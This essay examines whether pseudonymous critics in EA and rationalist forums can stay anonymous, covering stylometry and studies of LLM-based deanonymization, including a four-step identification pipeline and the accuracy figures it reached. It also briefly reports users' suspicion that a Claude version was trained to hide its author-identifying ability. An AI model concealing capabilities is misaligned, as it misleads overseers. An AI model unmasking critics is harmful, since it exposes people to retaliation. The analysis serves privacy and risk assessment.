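Open comments worked much better against a false claim in *Why People Use Burner Accounts*. The post alleged that well-connected people could spend money first and ask funders for it later. Its example was Future Forum, a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area in August 2022. Noise complaints from neighbours forced the organisers to change venues partway through, at short notice. The post claimed that the move had put them deep in debt and that Open Philanthropy had reportedly bailed them out, perhaps because they were on good terms with its staff.

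The lead organiser replied under his own name that the conference had received three grants, and he gave the dates and times of the approval emails (28 February, 5 July and 18 July). The last arrived 17 days before the conference opened. He explained that the budget had included money for emergencies and that the organisers had never been in debt. The head of a firm that had helped run the event confirmed this. The anonymous author struck through the passage, leaving it readable, and cited the organiser's comment as the reason. A commenter who had repeated the claim then corrected their comment.

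The organisers had an obvious interest in denying the story, and they posted no documents. But they gave exact dates that Open Philanthropy could have contradicted, and lying would have damaged their reputations. They also admitted what was true, and the lead organiser took responsibility for failing to plan for the neighbours.

The correction was possible only because the accusation named a conference. The post's general claim, that members of an inner circle can often get money without a written application, remained in place. It named no grant, so no grantee could respond by citing a date. An anonymous author who wants to avoid embarrassment may learn from this to be vague, which would make the next accusation less useful to readers and harder to correct.

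### Forum rules and people who vouch

The EA Forum and LessWrong both allow pseudonyms and throwaway accounts. Omega states in its profile that it is an anonymous account. LessWrong bans voting from second accounts, which limits fake support, and screens first posts, which limits poor writing. Neither measure tests whether an accusation is true.

The pseudonymous user wanted writers to go further and never use several throwaway accounts to argue for the same side, which the user considered grounds for a ban, or use even one to accuse somebody. The user thought an accuser who is afraid to sign should ask a trusted person to act for them or endorse the claim. Readers, in the user's view, should treat anonymous accusations at most as a starting point for an investigation by accountable people.

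Another user disagreed, arguing that an anonymous accusation can bring out evidence that people didn't know they had. Suppose an employee knows that a prominent person has behaved unethically, but won't speak openly for fear of retaliation. Two others have each seen something odd and dismissed it as a one-off. If the employee posts anonymously, the two may recognise the pattern and say so, and a respected colleague may then investigate.

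The pseudonymous user asked for a real example. Somebody described a man whom a rationalist organisation had defended until anonymous posts about his conduct appeared. The community then expelled him. The user replied that insiders had known who wrote the posts, and that the posts probably wouldn't have worked nearly as well otherwise. If so, the writers were anonymous only to outsiders, and the people deciding what to do could judge how far to trust them. The user also said that private reports to trusted people had a much better record than public posts from throwaway accounts. By the user's own standard, readers should be cautious about this claim, because it concerns private events they can't check and comes from someone who doesn't give a real name.

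The same arrangement could be useful to strangers if someone vouched for the author under their own name. They might write that they know the author, who worked at the company in 2022 and doesn't work for a competitor. Readers could then blame that person if any of this turned out to be false. The critic of Omega suggested that a small panel from different organisations review anonymous authors' credentials, funding and possible biases. Such a panel could have told readers whether Omega's authors had a stake in Conjecture's failure, without naming them.

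A panel vouching for an anonymous author could confirm that the author has worked on interpretability for five years, but not that the author is right about someone else's research. It could check private testimony more thoroughly by speaking to the sources or reading their messages, though this would take much longer and require the sources' consent.

The author would also have to trust everyone on the panel to keep the secret. One commenter thought trusted intermediaries could sign limited confidentiality agreements, but that this would solve only some of the problems. A critic of a major funder might struggle to find a suitable intermediary, because many of the best-known people in AI safety have received that funder's money. A lawyer from outside the field would not have that conflict and could confirm the critic's identity and employment, but would be less able to judge the critic's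 expertise.

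## Can a pseudonym still protect its owner?

A critic who posts under a pseudonym can still be identified. Suppose someone writes from a throwaway account that a safety organisation treated them badly during a trial period. If they mention moving from Toronto for the trial, a former colleague might recognise them. A stranger could notice that they begin sentences with "Granted", as they do in posts under their own name. If they opened the account with their usual email address, anyone who got into the forum's records could read it.

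These clues need separate precautions. A new writing style won't hide the move from Toronto, and neither a new style nor silence about the move will help if the forum's records leak. It takes fewer facts to identify someone in a small field. If each yes-or-no fact is true of half the candidates and the facts are unrelated, singling out one person among $N$ takes about $\log_2 N$ of them, which is 33 for the whole world but only nine for a field of 500 people. If one researcher in 50 has moved from Toronto, mentioning the move narrows the candidates about as much as five or six such facts.

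### Scott Alexander and the New York Times

The best-known dispute over a name in this community concerned Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex under his first and middle names. In June 2020 he took the blog down, saying that a New York Times reporter planned to print his full name. He feared that patients would find the blog and that people who had threatened him would find him. Thousands of readers signed a petition asking the newspaper to leave the name out. In January 2021 he published his full name himself and started a new blog on Substack, and the Times ran its article the following month.

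A determined reader could already have found Alexander's real name. He mainly wanted to prevent a patient or employer who searched for that name from finding the blog. His pseudonym had worked because most people had no reason to make the effort, and one article in a large newspaper could end that protection.

### A test on LessWrong and the EA Forum

Stylometry, which identifies authors from measurable habits of writing, makes it easier to identify a pseudonymous writer. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace applied it to political essays that either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison might have written. They counted ordinary words such as "by" and "to", because the use of a word like "war" depends more on the subject than on the writer, and concluded that Madison had written the essays.

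In *Linking Alt Accounts* (2023), Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who writes on LessWrong and the EA Forum, describes running a simple stylometry program on both forums. He reports that it consistently linked accounts when he trained it on half of the data and tested it on the other half, and that it found at least one secret second account he already knew about. He published neither the code nor the probabilities, and said he had looked at the output only enough to be fairly sure that the program worked.

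Kaufman's restraint protected other users, but it also means nobody else knows how often the program wrongly linked accounts belonging to different people. A similar tool for the technology site Hacker News made many such mistakes. In *Show HN*, the discussion where its maker presented it, one user with no second account reported that the tool had highlighted 19 of their 20 closest matches.

### Matching people by what they write about

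Language models can also use the facts that people mention. In February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, described a system that works in four steps:

1. A model reads someone's posts and summarises whatever might help to identify them, such as their work, interests and opinions.
2. The system searches a large set of other profiles for the most similar summaries.
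3. A model reasons about the best candidates and picks one, or none.
4. The system estimates how confident it is, and names nobody if its confidence falls below a threshold.

Two measures describe how well this works:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct names}}{\text{all names given}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct names}}{\text{people it could have found}}.$$

A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, because the system makes fewer guesses but gets more of them right.

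The researchers first tried a simpler method, using an AI agent that searched the web. They chose 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They then removed names and links from the users' profiles and asked the agent to identify them. It identified 226 correctly and 25 wrongly and gave no name for the rest, so recall was 67% and precision 90%. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

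The four-step system started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Scott Alexander worried about this kind of search, which goes from a real name to the writing. At 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the owners, or about 445 people, and made four or five wrong matches. An older method that compared lists of attributes such as employers and cities found 0.1%.

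In a harder task, the system had to match Reddit users' posts in the main film community with their posts in smaller ones, using only their opinions of films. Recall at 99% precision was 2.8%. The system did much better when people had written more. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

Lermen and colleagues warn that their test profiles were easier to identify than real pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their LinkedIn page may never have cared about anonymity, so they reveal more. Someone who keeps a secret account for criticism will probably avoid mentioning their employer's city. The researchers also tested transcripts of interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted to protect them. An agent named 11 of the 33 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of the names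 correct. They had to check the matches by hand and couldn't be certain.

### 125 unpublished words

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper found that a model could sometimes name an author without searching. She gave Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's latest model, 125 words from an unpublished draft about a television comedy and asked who had written them. It named her (Piper, 2026, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*). It also identified her as the author of a pupil's progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier.

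ChatGPT attributed the television draft to the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Gemini to Scott Alexander. To check that Claude wasn't using information from her account, Piper had a friend repeat the test on his own computer and got the same answer.

After a writer first posted on 17 April that Claude could identify her from her writing, other writers tried the same test, according to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026). Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, called himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet and was alarmed that Claude could reliably name him. The Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle, quoted in FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), needed 1,132 words from an unpublished science fiction novel. Tom Chivers succeeded with a passage from his 2019 book, according to Semafor's *AI tools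 are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026). His test is the weakest of these because the model may have seen the book in training.

In *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, Kaufman (2026) reports giving three models three short pieces of his own writing, two from unpublished blog posts and one from an email about ventilation at a dance. All three models identified him every time, but none recognised him in four college application drafts from 2003. The successes may not have depended on style alone, because the blog drafts described his family and the email mentioned dancers and musicians, all subjects he often writes about in public.

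The ability also varied between model versions. *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a follow-up to Stevens's post, reports that the next version, Opus 4.8, refused more often and never named the author when it did guess. Other users got mixed results. Some suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to hide the ability, while others thought Opus 4.8 was simply worse at several tasks.

These are all informal tests by people with a lot of public writing. People whom the model fails to recognise have less reason to report it, and several titles in the *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* on Gwern's website report successes. One of Piper's readers suggested that Claude guessed her first because it had learned that she often asks models to guess authors. That could explain some of her results but not McArdle's.

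### What happened when researchers counted

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) provides much better evidence. The researchers gave each model one text at a time, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Their largest set was 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so no model could have memorised them. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model tested, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

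The model also gave the right username for 31% of 1,258 new Reddit comments. Accuracy was 69% for users who had posted more than 500 times in the same community over the previous year, and 2% for those who hadn't posted there at all. The Reddit test linked comments to accounts, not legal names. But if someone who usually posts under their real name uses a burner account, linking the two accounts reveals the name.

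When the model's stated confidence was at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time, so a person using it could ignore its weak guesses and trust many of the rest. Human experts seem to be much worse at identifying authors. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) found that researchers picked the right author of a scientific text from closely related experts 11% of the time, compared with 42% for language models.

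Subject matter explains part of a model's success at identifying authors. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name researchers who worked on the topics of 34 recent papers. It named an author for 12% of the papers when given only five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When it read the whole text and tried to identify the authors, it succeeded for 76%. A critic who writes about their own speciality therefore reveals a lot about their identity through the topic alone.

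Neither this study nor Lermen's tested LessWrong or the EA Forum. But both forums are public, and their regular writers resemble the prolific Reddit users more than the inactive ones. Someone who has followed the usual advice to build a reputation by posting often is probably easy to recognise, while a newcomer with two short comments probably isn't.

### A short list of suspects

Suppose an organisation wants to know who wrote an anonymous critique of it. Software compares the critique with the signed writing of $N$ people. It flags the true author with probability $r$ and each innocent person with probability $f$, and there is a probability $\pi$ that the author is on the list. Over many such searches, the share of flagged people who are guilty is

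$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(N-\pi)f}.$$

With $r=80\%$ and $f=1\%$, the results are:

| People on the list | Author certainly on it | Even chance that the author is on it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 regular forum writers | 14% | 7% |
| 20 recent employees | 81% | 67% |

If software that compares writing styles wrongly flags 1% of the people it checks, it will flag about five innocent people in a group of 500, so a match is little more than a reason to look further. A match seems more convincing when the critique mentions a private meeting that only 20 people attended, because the list of suspects is much shorter. But if the author heard about the meeting from a friend and isn't on that list, everyone the software flags is innocent.

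A careful investigator could require more confidence before accepting a match. In a simulation by Lermen and colleagues where only one account in 10,000 had any match, the system still identified about 9% of the people it could have found, and 90% of its identifications were correct. A manager who pastes a post into a chatbot is unlikely to know how often its answers are wrong.

Errors are probably more common among friends and colleagues, who pick up each other's phrases. When Piper tested messages that a close friend had written in a group chat, Claude guessed two other members of the group, one of them Piper, instead of the friend. If such similarities raise the false-match rate from 1% to 5%, the 81% in the table falls to 46%.

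A person whom the software wrongly names as the author of an anonymous critique may never find out. A funder who suspects them can turn down their application without mentioning the critique, leaving them no chance to deny writing it. Even if they hear the accusation, it is hard to prove that they didn't write an anonymous post. Well-known writers may attract more of these false accusations, since ChatGPT and Gemini both guessed famous people when they failed to recognise Piper.

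Someone could also frame another person by imitating their writing. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users, giving it only each person's username and the name of a Reddit community, then asked it who had written the imitations. For 74 of the 166 users whom it knew well and had recognised from real comments, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the person being imitated. A stylistic match should therefore never be the only evidence against anyone.

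### Rewriting, separate accounts and records

The most common advice is to have an AI rewrite the text. Kaufman recommended this in 2023, and it helps. When Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the style of anonymous reviews, the share that two models could attribute to the right person fell from about 41% to 15%. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 17% to 10%. For papers it fell only from 35% to 31%, since a rewritten paper still has the same subject and findings.

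Rewriting helps familiar authors least. Opus 5.5 named the writers of 32 out of 34 stories by people it described as very familiar, and an average of 27.5 after the stories were rewritten. Rewriting with AI also conflicts with LessWrong's rules. The site forbids AI text in a new user's first post and automatically rejects much of it, so a critic with a new account must write in their own style or risk rejection. Kaufman half-jokingly suggested asking an AI to rewrite everything in the style of Kelsey Piper, so that Piper could deny her own anonymous posts. If many people did this, readers might also blame her for posts she didn't write.

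Using a separate account for each post limits how much text anyone can connect, but a model can still compare each post with those the writer has signed. Leaving an old account and opening a new one isn't reliable either. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into two parts with a year's gap between them, and matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. Keeping one pseudonym for a long time builds a record that earns readers' trust, but that record also gives software more text to compare.

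A critic can leave out facts that might identify them. If the post in the opening example didn't mention Toronto, the trial period or the date, fewer people could recognise its author, but the organisation couldn't check the story and readers would have less reason to believe it. Someone the author trusts could interview them, confirm the details privately and publish an account in different words. That would hide the author's style, though colleagues might still recognise the events.

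The forum's own records are a separate risk. An EA Forum user called 98373 complained that users can't delete their posts, or their comments after a certain time, and asked for better protection for people who criticise governments. The head of the Forum's team replied that staff could help users with their data and that an account needs only an email address and a username, neither of which has to identify the user. But the team, which had the equivalent of fewer than two full-time staff the year before, couldn't promise state-of-the-art security. The team's head advised anyone in physical danger not to give websites identifying information.

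A design mistake can reveal a site's users even if nobody breaks in. Lermen and colleagues mention an economics forum whose method of generating usernames let researchers recover the internet addresses behind 66% of posts. Deleting text, where a site allows it, doesn't change an AI model that has already trained on it.

AI companies could make their models refuse to name authors, but refusals depend on how people reach the model. When Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on 1,258 Reddit comments, it gave no answer for 323 of them through Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the interface used in most of their tests. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can block a determined investigator, because each step of their method looks like ordinary summarising or searching. They suggest that forums limit bulk downloads, which would make mass searches harder but wouldn't stop someone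 from copying a single post.

### Criticism after anonymity

A pseudonymous critic now has to consider future models as well as present ones. Anyone can use newer software to try to identify who wrote the burner posts of early 2023. Models also make better use of the same knowledge when they reason for longer. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 had only slight knowledge of, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest effort setting to 38% at the highest.

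The employee who was afraid to question Open Philanthropy's grants faced an expected cost of up to $20,000 for signing the question, and a burner account seemed to remove almost all of it. If software has a 30% chance of exposing them while they still depend on the funder, using the burner has an expected cost of up to $6,000. They may still post, but someone with less reason to speak may not. People with little signed writing run less risk, but they are often newcomers who have seen less of how organisations work.

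The planned alignment journal, which wants to name its referees only once it accepts a paper, will face this problem soon. Referees who recommend rejection have the most to fear from an angry author, who will have the full text of their reviews. Many referees will be specialists with long public records, the reviewers current models recognise best.
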